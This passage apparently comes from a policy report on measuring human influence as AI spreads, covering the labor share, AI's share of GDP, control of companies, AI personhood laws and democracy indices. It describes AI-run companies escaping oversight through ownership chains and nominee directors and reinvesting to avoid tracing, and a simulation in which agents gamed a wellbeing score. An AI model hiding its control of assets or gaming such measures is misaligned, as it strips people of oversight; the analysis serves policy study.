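| Also leaving out depreciation | $15.0 trillion | 76% |

Employees' pay is the same $11.4 trillion in every row.

### The record low and the objection to it

The American labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. In February, *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) reported an earlier record low of 53.8 percent. The BLS first estimated the second-quarter share at 52.9 percent, as *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in August. A floor set between 52.8 and 52.9 percent would therefore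 have been met in August and breached after the revision a few weeks later.

The share has probably fallen again since. In the third quarter, businesses' labor cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Labor's share of that output therefore declined unless prices fell at least as fast. A different official measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, dropped to 49.6 percent. This year could become the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

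Richard DiSalvo and Erica York of the Tax Foundation, an American tax policy institute, object that people misread these figures. Their paper *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* traces each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026.

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| After-tax profits, interest and rent | Nearly 17 |
| Income of proprietorships and partnerships | 6.7 |
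| Depreciation | Nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports, minus subsidies | 7.0 |
| Corporate income taxes | 2.8 |

Without depreciation and taxes, about 74 cents of each dollar remain, and 50.4 cents is 68.3 percent of that. Depreciation accounts for roughly 10 to 12 of the 18 percentage points between 50.4 and 68.3 percent, depending on which is subtracted first, and taxes account for the rest. Owners of capital receive 22.6 percent of net income, or 31.7 percent if all self-employment income is counted as theirs.

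The BLS figure also differs by leaving out government, nonprofits and farms, and by adding an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working. DiSalvo and York calculate that the BLS method treated less than a fifth of self-employed income as a return on capital in 1990 and about half today. Part of the decline in the official series therefore comes from how it divides the earnings of people like the Uber driver between labor and capital.

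Karabarbounis supports some of this criticism but prefers to keep depreciation in the measure, because replacing worn-out equipment uses real resources and because statisticians have to estimate depreciation, which adds error to net figures. He also points out that economies' shift toward software and computers, which lose value quickly, mechanically lowers the gross labor share. A boom in data centers would lower it in the same way.

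Whether a floor should use the net or the gross labor share depends on what the floor protects. Money used to replace an old server isn't available for other spending, so the net share is a better guide to people's spending power. But replacing servers is also part of the cost of producing without people, so the gross share is a better guide to how far production depends on people.

DiSalvo and York show that the net share is not at a record low. It was about 69 percent in the late 1940s, rose to about 75 percent in the 1970s and has since come back down. This weakens the headlines about a record low, but both the gross and the net share have declined over the past 50 years. Little of that decline can be due to recent AI. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low came mostly from older automation, cost cutting and capital spending.

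A law that set a 50 percent floor for the labor share without specifying how to measure it would be unenforceable. In 2026, the U.S. labor share was below 50 percent by one official measure, just above it by another and well above it by the Tax Foundation's.

### How the share can fall without a lost job

Suppose a country's income is 100 and pay makes up 50 of it. New data centers then add 20 to income, including 2 in pay. Total pay rises to 52 and total income to 120, so the labor share falls from 50 to 43.3 percent, though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

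The fall comes from a change in the mix of industries. In Karabarbounis's data for 1987 to 2021, labor received 89 percent of the income in health care, 29 percent in utilities and 8 percent in real estate, so the national share drops when an industry like utilities grows faster than the rest. Karabarbounis attributes practically all of the decline in the American share since 1987 to falls within industries, not to changes in the mix. Someone applying a floor designed around that history could easily mistake the effect of a data center boom for a decline within industries.

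The fall to 43.3 percent is misleading if the data centers render films for foreign studios, because the country's other employers still need their workers as much as before. But if the data centers run AI systems that are about to take over those workers' jobs, the fall is an early warning.

Automation is also only one possible cause of a fall in the labor share. In the model that Karabarbounis uses to organize the research, the share depends on how productive capital is, what it costs, how far companies can raise prices above their costs, and how far employers can hold pay below what workers contribute. If the companies in the original economy raised their prices by 10 percent and kept wages the same, income would rise to 110 and the labor share would fall to 45.5 percent without any new technology. The remedy for that is competition policy. A tariff can also lower the share, because the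 gross measures count tariff revenue as income that did not go to labor.

### Raising the share without raising influence

A government that had promised to keep the labor share at 50 percent would now have to raise it by 6.7 points. Most cheap ways to do so would not increase human influence.

| Response to the data centers | Pay | Income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 120 | 43.3% |
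| Owners relabel 8 of profit as their own salaries | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Companies spend 8 of profit on make-work jobs | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Companies pay 8 of profit to a few executives | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| The government spends 16 on make-work jobs | 68 | 136 | 50% |
| The data centers pay 16 in license fees to a foreign affiliate | 52 | 104 | 50% |
| The government taxes 8 of profit and pays it out to residents | 52 | 120 | 43.3% |

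The cheapest way to raise the measured labor share is to relabel profit as pay, since the same people keep the same money. Relabeling already happens on a large scale in the opposite direction, from pay to profit. The economics blogger econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on American business owners who changed their companies' legal form to save tax, so that income once counted as pay became profit. Many were in finance, health care and professional services, where the owners often do the work themselves. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the labor share's decline to this change. Penalties for falling below a minimum labor share would give the same owners a reason to change back.

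Make-work gives people an income but not leverage, because the employer would be better off if they stayed at home. A government needs twice as much make-work as companies do to raise the labor share by the same amount. This is because national accounts value most government output at what it costs, so each new public salary raises national income as well as pay. Government make-work would have no effect on the BLS series, which excludes government.

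High executive pay raises the labor share because the official definition of pay includes bonuses and the gains from many stock options. If a thousand employees of an AI company cash in their options after a good year, the labor share rises. As econjared points out, the labor share can rise while low earners fall behind. Counting each person's pay only up to some maximum would solve that problem, but it would not stop make-work.

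A license fee paid abroad raises the labor share because national accounts treat it as the purchase of a foreign service, which reduces domestic income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model of a country that imports its AI. In the model, such fees take about an eighth of output, and possibly much more as AI spreads. If an economy with an output of 100 and pay of 50 sent an eighth of its output abroad, its labor share would rise from 50 to 57 percent. A country that depended on foreign AI would therefore score better on this measure than one that owned its own.

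The last row of the table shows the opposite fault in the measure. Residents gain 8 in spending power, but the labor share does not change because transfers don't count as pay. A government judged by the labor share alone would therefore score better by subsidizing pointless jobs than by sending people the money.

One simulation suggests that AI systems could find such gaps on their own. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes an enforceable limit based on a score that multiplies measures of people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability. When software agents learned by trial and error to raise the score, they settled on heavy automation with little redistribution, which scored well but defeated the score's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs its own minimum. The simulation had only three agents and did not use the labor share, so it shows that this can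 happen but not how often it would.

### Pay, leverage and the share

Using the labor share to measure influence means assuming that pay gives people spending power, that being needed as workers gives them leverage, and that the share tracks both.

The premise about spending power is mostly sound. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, so what households want determines much of what companies produce. But households also spend dividends, rent and pensions, and Karabarbounis stresses that workers and owners are not separate groups of people. A retired nurse with a house and a pension has no labor income. Spending depends much more on labor income among the poorer half of Americans, who according to econjared own no stocks.

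Spending power is also partly relative. In the data center example, workers have 52 to spend instead of 50, so they can buy more of anything that companies can make more of. But the supply of land is fixed, so if everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it, workers could afford half of it before the data centers and only 43.3 percent afterward. Kulveit and colleagues worry about an extreme version of this, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable in a growing economy.

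Being needed gives people leverage, but the labor share measures this badly because it reflects only what people earn, while their leverage depends on what would stop if they stopped working. In arts and entertainment, 81 percent of income goes to labor, compared with 29 percent in utilities, yet a strike at power stations would do far more damage than one at theaters.

Two economies can have the same labor share even if only one of them needs workers. Suppose that in the first, output is √(K × L), where K is machines and L is labor, so neither can produce anything without the other. In the second, output is K + L, because machines can do everything that people do. If K and L are equal and markets are competitive, the labor share is 50 percent in both.

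| Workers who stop working | Output lost if people and machines need each other | Output lost if machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 29% | 25% |
| Nine in ten | 68% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

Suppose labor receives half of all income in two economies, but only the first needs human labor to produce anything. A general strike would stop the first economy completely, while the second would keep half its output. AI could therefore remove much of people's leverage before the labor share changed. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) expects advanced AI to move the economy from the first kind of production to the second. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in a world where AI can do all essential work, "we would not be missed".

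The labor share tracks spending power loosely and leverage poorly, so the premise that it tracks both is the weakest of the three. A regulator interested in leverage would learn more by tracking from year to year how long the power grid, ports, hospitals and payment system could run without their staff.

### Whether transfers can replace leverage

Oil-rich rentier states are the closest real example of governments that need little of their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this weakens citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and a government with its own money can buy the loyalty of the groups that could remove it, such as the army and wealthy families. By contrast, states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to provide public schooling and wider political rights.

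Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, connect this history to the labor share. They cite evidence that mineral-rich economies tend to have low labor shares, large gaps in wealth and poor records on democratic freedom, often under monarchs or a few oligarchs. Their counterexample is Norway, which is still a democracy and puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

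Norway shows that a country can receive large resource revenues without losing popular control. It was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that it matters which comes first. But Norway does not show that government transfers can replace the leverage people have when the state needs them, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the army and the police. Even the least democratic oil states need some people to guard the rulers and run the wells. The comparison with oil states may therefore understate how much influence people would lose if AI could do those jobs too.

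Government transfers alone replace people's income but not their leverage, because someone who lives on these payments has nothing to withhold. Recipients' votes protect the payments, along with courts and officials who will enforce the election results. People can keep both the money and their influence at a labor share close to zero as long as these protections work, but they can lose both if the protections fail.

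Owning capital gives people a stronger claim than receiving a yearly payment, although the value of capital also depends on the courts. Yearly payments can leave ownership very unequal. In Wossnig's simulation, a universal income funded by income tax left the Gini coefficient for wealth near 0.63, about the same as before, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount. Taxing wealth itself lowered the coefficient to about 0.15.

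### What economic models imply for a permanent floor

A permanent floor assumes that a falling labor share is always bad for people, whatever the cause. Economic models differ on whether this is true.

Autor and Kausik find that wages can rise while the labor share falls. The average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per hour, so automation that lowers the share still raises wages if output per hour grows enough. If output per hour is $100 and the share is 60 percent, the wage is $60. If automation raises output per hour to $120 and lowers the share to 55 percent, the wage is $66. They show that, in a competitive economy, the share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of labor. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all 12 industrialized countries they studied, and that in the United States a 1 percent fall in the share,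 such as from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent.

If that is right, a floor at today's level would keep workers poorer than they could be, and its defenders would have to argue that the leverage is worth the lost pay. However, the estimates come from a simplified production function and are averages, so workers in some occupations could still lose a lot. They also rest on the assumption that innovation or investment caused the share to fall. If the cause is instead companies' market power, Autor and Kausik expect lower wages. A floor would make more sense in that case, although stronger competition would deal with the cause directly.

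Restrepo's model goes much further. It assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the work. Pay therefore has a ceiling and total income does not. The labor share can be no higher than

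H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the low end, ten billion people come to 10^26. The labor share could then be at most 50 percent when computers reach 10^26 operations per second, 9 percent at 10^27 and 1 percent at 10^28. Restrepo puts today's capacity at 10^21, so the limit would have no effect for some time and would then tighten quickly.

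Total wages in this model never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so together they must earn at least as much as before. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI for these resources. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about that case.

A permanent floor would be very costly in this world because, if pay cannot exceed W, a floor of F limits total income to W/F. With pay stuck at 60 and a floor of 50 percent, income could never exceed 120, however much more the computers could produce. Income could grow further only if people were given salaries unrelated to their work, which are in effect transfers. It would be simpler to pay the transfers openly, or to follow Restrepo's suggestion and treat computing power as a public resource whose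 returns everyone shares.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call this future possible and radical, and highlight Restrepo's analysis of how it might arrive. In that analysis, wages adjust smoothly if computing power is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is AI's abilities, wages change abruptly whenever AI learns a new kind of work. Abrupt changes would make a floor on the labor share harder to enforce in time, because the data arrive late. The first estimate for April to June came out only in August.

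In other models, new tasks keep the labor share up. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, a blog post by lydianottingham, explains several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If there is no limit to the complexity of useful work, people can move on to harder tasks as AI takes over the easier ones, and labor keeps its share, at least at first. If human work has a maximum complexity, AI eventually reaches it and the share collapses. In the scenario with unlimited complexity, a permanent floor on the labor share would rarely restrict anyone, and it would protect people if the share fell after all.

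The blog post gives two reasons to doubt that new tasks will be enough. First, new jobs may only recombine old skills. For instance, writing instructions for an AI system consists of describing a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. Second, the more people earn from a task, the more a company gains by automating it, so high wages encourage automation that then eliminates those wages.

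Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans by law or custom even when AI could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing, but society gives up a growing part of its potential output. Only in this scenario does policy deliberately keep the labor share up. The choice of which jobs to reserve would matter a great deal, because a thousand judges have more influence over society than a thousand waiters, even if both groups add the same amount to the labor share.

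Nobody knows which of these models is right, and a permanent floor works well only if new tasks keep appearing or society is willing to pay for reserved jobs. A floor that expires unless lawmakers renew it would be less risky.

### Measuring the AI share of GDP

A data center boom and a rise in oil profits both lower the labor share. The AI share of GDP, another metric on Kulveit and colleagues' list, would distinguish between them. A limit on the AI share would set a maximum, instead of the minimum that a limit on the labor share would set.

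Official statistics do not report such a figure, because spending on AI is scattered across cloud computing, software, professional services and other categories. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate it for the United States by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and human labor, and it sells AI services to everyone else. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

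| Part of AI GDP | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | + 164.4 |
| Electricity | − 11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | − 11.0 |
| Data center labor | − 0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

That is less than 1 percent of the American economy, and about as much as the country's passenger airlines take in. The total is rough because Korinek and McKelvey had to assume that companies split their computing evenly between training and serving users, and that AI services sell for one and a half times the cost of the computing behind them.

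A more serious problem is that the AI share depends on the prices used. AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025 in dollars, but by roughly 2,600 percent after adjusting for quality, because the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94 percent a year. At 2023 prices, the island's output in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, nearly as much as the whole American economy produces in a year. The AI share could therefore be under 1 percent or close to 100 percent. Neither number measures how much of the country's work or decision-making AI has taken over. The quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between these scores and economic value is uncertain.

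A ceiling in dollars would be misleading if AI's price fell as it did more work. If AI did twice as much work at a quarter of the price, spending on it would halve, and so would its measured share. Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change once AI competes directly with human workers. Its price may then fall more slowly or even rise, and its share could jump without any sudden change in what AI does.

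Counting physical units avoids the problem of prices but makes the measure easier to manipulate. Wossnig describes an objection to proposed taxes on tokens. AI companies design the software that divides text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without changing what the system does. Electricity or computing power would be harder to disguise, though companies could still move the machines abroad.

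The AI share is still useful as a warning sign, particularly if statisticians publish it in dollars, in computing power and adjusted for quality. The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) urges statistics agencies to start building separate accounts for AI now. Earlier changes to national accounts took decades, and a regulator cannot enforce a ceiling on the AI share until an agency produces the figure.

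### The labor share as an official goal

Governments already use the labor share as a goal, but not as a binding limit. The United Nations adopted it as indicator 10.4.1 of the Sustainable Development Goals, under a target calling for fiscal, wage and social protection policies that bring greater equality. The UN set no minimum level or penalty. The original indicator covered wages and social protection transfers together, and the UN later shortened it to the labor share of GDP. The choice between the two would affect a floor, because transfers count only toward the broader indicator. In the data center example, paying out 8 in transfers would raise the broader indicator from 43.3 to 50 percent and leave the narrower one unchanged.

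China's five-year plans have repeatedly called for a larger share of income to go to labor before taxes and transfers. The plan for 2011 to 2015 also set a goal of pay growing in step with productivity. econjared gives a formula in which the labor share changes by pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. Real pay would therefore have to grow faster than productivity to raise the share, since growing at the same rate would only hold it steady.

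These plans treat the labor share as a matter of income and consumption. In China, a higher labor share could make workers considerably richer without giving them any more say over their employers or the state, because the law allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party leads.

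## Establishing who controls institutions and capital

People who lose their leverage as workers might keep some as owners and voters. An indicator of human control over capital and institutions would measure how much they have left. But a company's owners often don't decide what it does, and official records contain far more information about who owns companies than about who makes their decisions.

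### Title, income, votes and control

A teacher's pension fund might invest in a car company. A custodian bank holds legal title to the shares, so the company's register shows the bank's name. The teacher has the right to the income, because the dividends go into the pension. The fund's manager votes at shareholder meetings. The car company's executives have most of the effective control, which is the ability to determine what an institution or asset does, regardless of who holds legal title.

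An owner can control a company through a chain of other companies while having a right to only a small share of its income. For example, an owner might hold 51 percent of company A, which holds 51 percent of company B, which holds 51 percent of company C. If a simple majority elects each board, the owner chooses A's directors, and through them B's and C's. But the owner's share of C's income is only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or 13.3 percent.

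| Company | Who elects the board | Top owner's share of the income | Other shareholders' share of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The top owner | 51% | 49% |
| B | A's board | 26% | 74% |
| C | B's board | 13.3% | 86.7% |

If the company at the top of the chain is run by AI agents and has no shareholders of its own, and all the other shareholders are people, then people have a claim to 86.7 percent of C's income but cannot elect a single director at any of the three companies. They may be able to block a few changes, such as a rewrite of a company's constitution, which often needs a larger majority. Under a floor on human ownership, C would therefore count as 86.7 percent human-owned if the measure were income, and not human-owned at all if the measure were who elects the board.

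Longer chains widen the gap between control and income. In a chain of ten companies, the top owner can control the last one while receiving only 0.12 percent of its income. Unequal voting rights and low turnout have a similar effect. If some shares carry ten votes and the rest carry one, just over 9 percent of the shares can outvote all the others. Someone with 30 percent of ordinary shares has a majority whenever fewer than 60 percent of the shares are voted.

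Adding up ownership across an economy brings a further complication. If C runs a business worth $100 million and A and B own nothing but their stakes, the three companies together have a market value of $177 million. People directly hold 49 percent of each company, so they own 49 percent of that total, although they have a claim to 86.7 percent of the only actual business. A statistician should therefore count each business once and classify it by who controls it:

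K = Σ vⱼcⱼ / Σ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of business j, and cⱼ is 1 if humans have effective control of it and 0 if they don't. For the chain with AI at the top, K is zero. The main difficulty in calculating K is determining each cⱼ.

### How officials trace control

Governments already trace control through chains of companies, mainly to catch money launderers and tax evaders. They look for the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. Most countries follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, and many set the threshold for beneficial ownership at about 25 percent of the shares or votes.

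An ownership threshold needs a rule for chains of companies. Multiplying the stakes gives the top owner 13.3 percent of C, which is below 25 percent, so a register that used only this method would omit the person who controls C. British law instead treats a person with a majority stake at every link as holding the entire final stake, here 51 percent. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 uses multiplication to measure ownership and a separate test for control at each level. The British method or the EU's control test is the right model for a floor on human control.

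People can stay below an ownership threshold by splitting a stake among themselves. For example, five relatives with 20 percent each can run a company together, but none of them reaches a 25 percent threshold unless the rules add up the stakes of people who act jointly.

More fundamentally, these rules assume that a person ultimately owns or controls every company. Under the international standards, a bank that cannot find anyone who owns or controls a corporate customer identifies a senior manager instead. The bank's records for companies below the AI-run one in the ownership chain would therefore name a human, perhaps one who controls nothing. A regulator who measured the share of companies with a named human would get 100 percent. These fallback entries need a separate label because they may be the cases that matter most.

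Coverage is also patchy. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the requirement to report their beneficial owners to the federal government. To enforce a minimum level of human control over capital, the US would first have to restore some form of that requirement.

### Nominee directors and fronting

Owners who want to stay hidden can pay a nominee director, whose name appears in the public record while somebody else makes the decisions. In 2012, the Guardian, the BBC and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominees who together served more than 21,500 companies. With an average of about 770 companies each, a nominee who worked 2,000 hours a year could give each company a little over two and a half hours. Some nominees signed an undated letter of resignation and a document handing their powers back to the real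 owner.

An AI-run company could use the same paperwork, and it could also be harder to expose. A hidden human owner usually wants to spend the money, so investigators can trace it to a house or a yacht. If an AI system reinvested everything, they would have no such purchases to trace.

South Africa's black economic empowerment laws are closer to a floor, because they reward companies for reaching set levels of black ownership. The standard scorecard has separate targets for black shareholders' voting rights and economic interest, each about a quarter of the company. Companies with better scores have an advantage in bidding for public contracts. Some companies have responded with fronting, in which black owners or managers appear on paper but have little power or get little of the money.

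The best-known case concerns locomotives that South Africa's passenger rail agency ordered from a local company, Swifambo, under a contract worth about 3.5 billion rand. A Spanish manufacturer, Vossloh España, built them. In 2017, a High Court judge set the contract aside, finding that Swifambo was a token participant that Vossloh paid for the use of its empowerment rating. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2018. The agreement between the two companies was important evidence because it left Swifambo with little to do.

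South African law makes fronting a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines of up to 10 percent of turnover for companies. Fronting includes discouraging black appointees from participating substantially in the company's core activities, and paying black participants less than the documents promise. A floor on human control could use the participation test directly. The payment test would be less useful because people can receive everything the documents promise and still make no decisions, as C's shareholders do.

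South Africa also shows the limits of relying on complaints for enforcement. Cheated shareholders and losing bidders have a reason to report fronting, but someone paid to lend their name to an AI-run company has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

### Bans on AI ownership and corporate office

Lawmakers could forbid AI to own capital instead of measuring how much it controls. Several American states have moved in this direction, though mostly for other reasons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a reaction to campaigns to extend legal personhood to nature, animals and sentient AI. Utah's provision, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers weather, plants and astronomical objects.

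Newer proposals focus on AI. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, including companies that have named AI-powered robots as chief executives and candidates who have tried to run AI systems for public office. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022, and four states had enacted one by September.

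| Place | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Rules out legal personhood for AI, among other nonhuman things | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Ohio | Would also bar AI from owning or controlling property, and from serving as an officer, director or manager | In a House committee in April 2026 |
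| Missouri | Would bar AI from legal personhood and from corporate office | Not enacted by September 2026 |
| Argentina | Would create companies that AI agents run, with human shareholders optional | Still a proposal in October 2026 |

The Tennessee entry comes from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The Ohio entries come from an Ohio Legislative Service Commission analysis and the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page. The Missouri provisions come from the Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*.

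The four enacted laws change little in the short run, since American law already does not treat AI systems as persons. Their main effect is to stop judges from changing that. They leave a large gap by not addressing whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. A corporation is a legal person and can own almost anything, so an AI system that directs one can use its property without holding title to it. The Ohio and Missouri bills would close part of the gap by reserving corporate offices for humans, but a human nominee who signs whatever the system proposes would satisfy a ban on AI directors. Ohio's bill would also bar AI from being a "controller" of property, which addresses the problem more directly, but enforcing that provision would require evidence about who actually makes the decisions.

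A ban must also establish who owns what an autonomous system earns. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), when ownership is unclear, nobody can legally use the property or borrow against it, nobody has a reason to maintain it, and fraud becomes easier.

Argentina's government is moving in the opposite direction. Its bill would let AI agents or robots run a "non-human corporation" that signs contracts and holds assets. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that such a company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its debts. Presidencia de la Nación, the office of President Javier Milei, defended the plan against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, arguing that legal personhood is a well-tested way to give an organization its own assets and centralize its legal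 relationships. Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, leaned toward seeing the plan as a fascination with technology rather than a real business prospect, but advised readers to stay alert.

PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that these companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners. It is unclear what a company without shareholders would disclose. If it named its legal representative, the register would show a human in charge of a company meant to run without one. Liability doesn't establish control either, because the promoter who must pay the company's debts has a strong motive to watch it but may have no means of stopping it.

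AI Frontiers makes a serious case against blanket bans. It argues that an advanced agent with its own goals might obey the law if it had property to lose, and that it is unclear whether legal status would weaken or strengthen human control. It also concedes that AI systems could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth and political power, and that a company could create many voters by copying one agent. It prefers narrow bans, such as bans on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. Narrow bans would also suit a floor better, since each one specifies a power that an auditor can look for.

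*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a middle course, the "A-corp", an entity that AI runs and humans own. In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, it argues that governments can redistribute the gains from automation, wherever they go, and that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. That answer is reasonable as long as elected officials decide what the government does.

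### What democracy indices would miss

The best-known measures of democracy rely on expert judgment. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions, usually with several experts for each. A statistical model then combines the ratings and allows for experts who are stricter or less reliable than others. V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers whether voters choose officials, how clean elections are, who may vote, and how free people are to speak and organize.

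These questions cover much of what a floor should protect, and the answers would change if a government used AI to censor opponents or rig a vote count. But they would miss elected officials coming to rely on AI for their decisions. Suppose two parties alternate in power after fair elections, and ministers from both ask the same AI system to draft the budget. If the ministers adopt nearly every draft, budgets may hardly differ from one government to the next. The index might not change, because the officials would still be elected and the press would still be free. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the extreme case, in which formal authority persists after effective influence has disappeared.

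Expert coding can in principle measure informal power. V-Dem already asks experts how often a country's highest court merely reflects the government's wishes, and whether other states control the country's domestic policy. Experts could also rate how often a minister's view prevails when it conflicts with an AI system's advice. But they learn about courts from public rulings and disputes, and a minister who takes advice from software leaves no public record of it. They would need records from inside the ministry, such as the minister's position before and after reading the advice.

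A high rate of agreement would not prove a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A minister who wants shorter hospital waits and gets them by following the system's plan has achieved a human goal. Elections won on promises of new policies would provide better evidence. If policy barely changes after several of these, voters have less influence than the index suggests, though debt, treaties or courts could also be preventing change.

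Another weakness of expert indices as the basis for a legal limit is that a government facing penalties for a falling score would argue that the experts had become more pessimistic. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little of the recent worldwide decline in democracy that expert ratings report. Experts may have become more pessimistic, or they may be noticing real damage that election results miss.

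### The AI Power Disparity Index

A proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure power between groups instead of rating whole countries. It would start with four groups: academia, civil society, governments and the technology sector. The index would define power as a relationship between two parties, so each score would measure one group's power over another. For each pair, it would use an adapted version of a framework by the political scientist Robert Dahl.

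| Dimension | Example: a cloud company's power over a ministry |
|---|---|
| Bases: the resources it can draw on | The data centers that run the ministry's software |
| Means: how it uses them | A threat to end the contract |
| Scope: which behavior it can affect | The ministry's choice of AI system |
| Degree: how much it changes the odds | The chance that the ministry buys the company's system rises from 20% to 90% |
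| Cost to the powerful party | One lost contract |
| Cost of refusing | A year of moving to another provider |

Keeping the dimensions separate is more informative than using simple ownership data, which describe only the bases. A company might have enormous computing resources but no practical way to influence a ministry that runs its own computers.

The index does not exist yet. Its designers recommend settling the details through the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. They want participants from all the groups, so people from technology companies would help decide how to measure those companies' power. Anonymity limits how far prominent participants can dominate the others, but participants would still have a stake in the result.

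The index would have two gaps if it were used to set a minimum level of human influence. It measures the power of the groups that shape AI but doesn't treat AI systems as holders of power, so a technology company's score could stay the same even if its managers lost control of it to the AI systems that run it. The index also focuses on power that somebody exercises, so a cloud company that could shut down a ministry but never threatens to might score low, although the ministry's officials may well take the possibility into account. The designers don't aim for an equal balance of power, since they think some differences are desirable, such as governments' power to regulate companies. The index would be more useful for tracking which humans are gaining power over others.

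### Whether owning capital keeps humans in charge

Millidge (2025) argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that humans could lose power even if they own the machines and live on the returns. This challenges a common reply to worries about wages, which is that such ownership would keep humans in charge. Millidge compares their position to that of Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and dominated politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries, the aristocrats had become minor players, even in countries where nobody overthrew them.

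Millidge gives several reasons why landlords' capital did not save them. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, which grew much faster than income from farmland. Diversifying would not have solved this, because much of the growth took place in new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in, just as today's index funds leave out most startups. Landlords also knew what a field would yield, so they could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus. They had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so part of the gain went to the industrialist. In an AI economy, part of the gain could go to independent AI agents.

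Millidge argues that these leaks compound, so the original owners' share shrinks geometrically even if they lose only 1 percent of it to newcomers in each round of growth. At that rate, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. However, only new wealth leaks, so the share falls more slowly than it would if existing wealth leaked too. If the economy doubles in each round and the owners keep half of the gains on their capital, their share falls by a quarter each time, to about 24 percent of its original size after five rounds. The argument also depends on wealth leaking in only one direction. If AI agents lost wealth to humans at the same rate, the human share would settle at half.

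The last of Millidge's reasons matters most for measurement. Shareholders can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses by managers, who know far more about the company and have only one company to think about. AI managers that think faster and coordinate better would weaken owners' control further, so people could pass the practical point of no return while they still owned everything. A minimum level set for human ownership would then be breached too late to serve as a warning.

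One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty. The rich heirs show that ownership can preserve comfort, but they no longer have their ancestors' power to decide what the country does.

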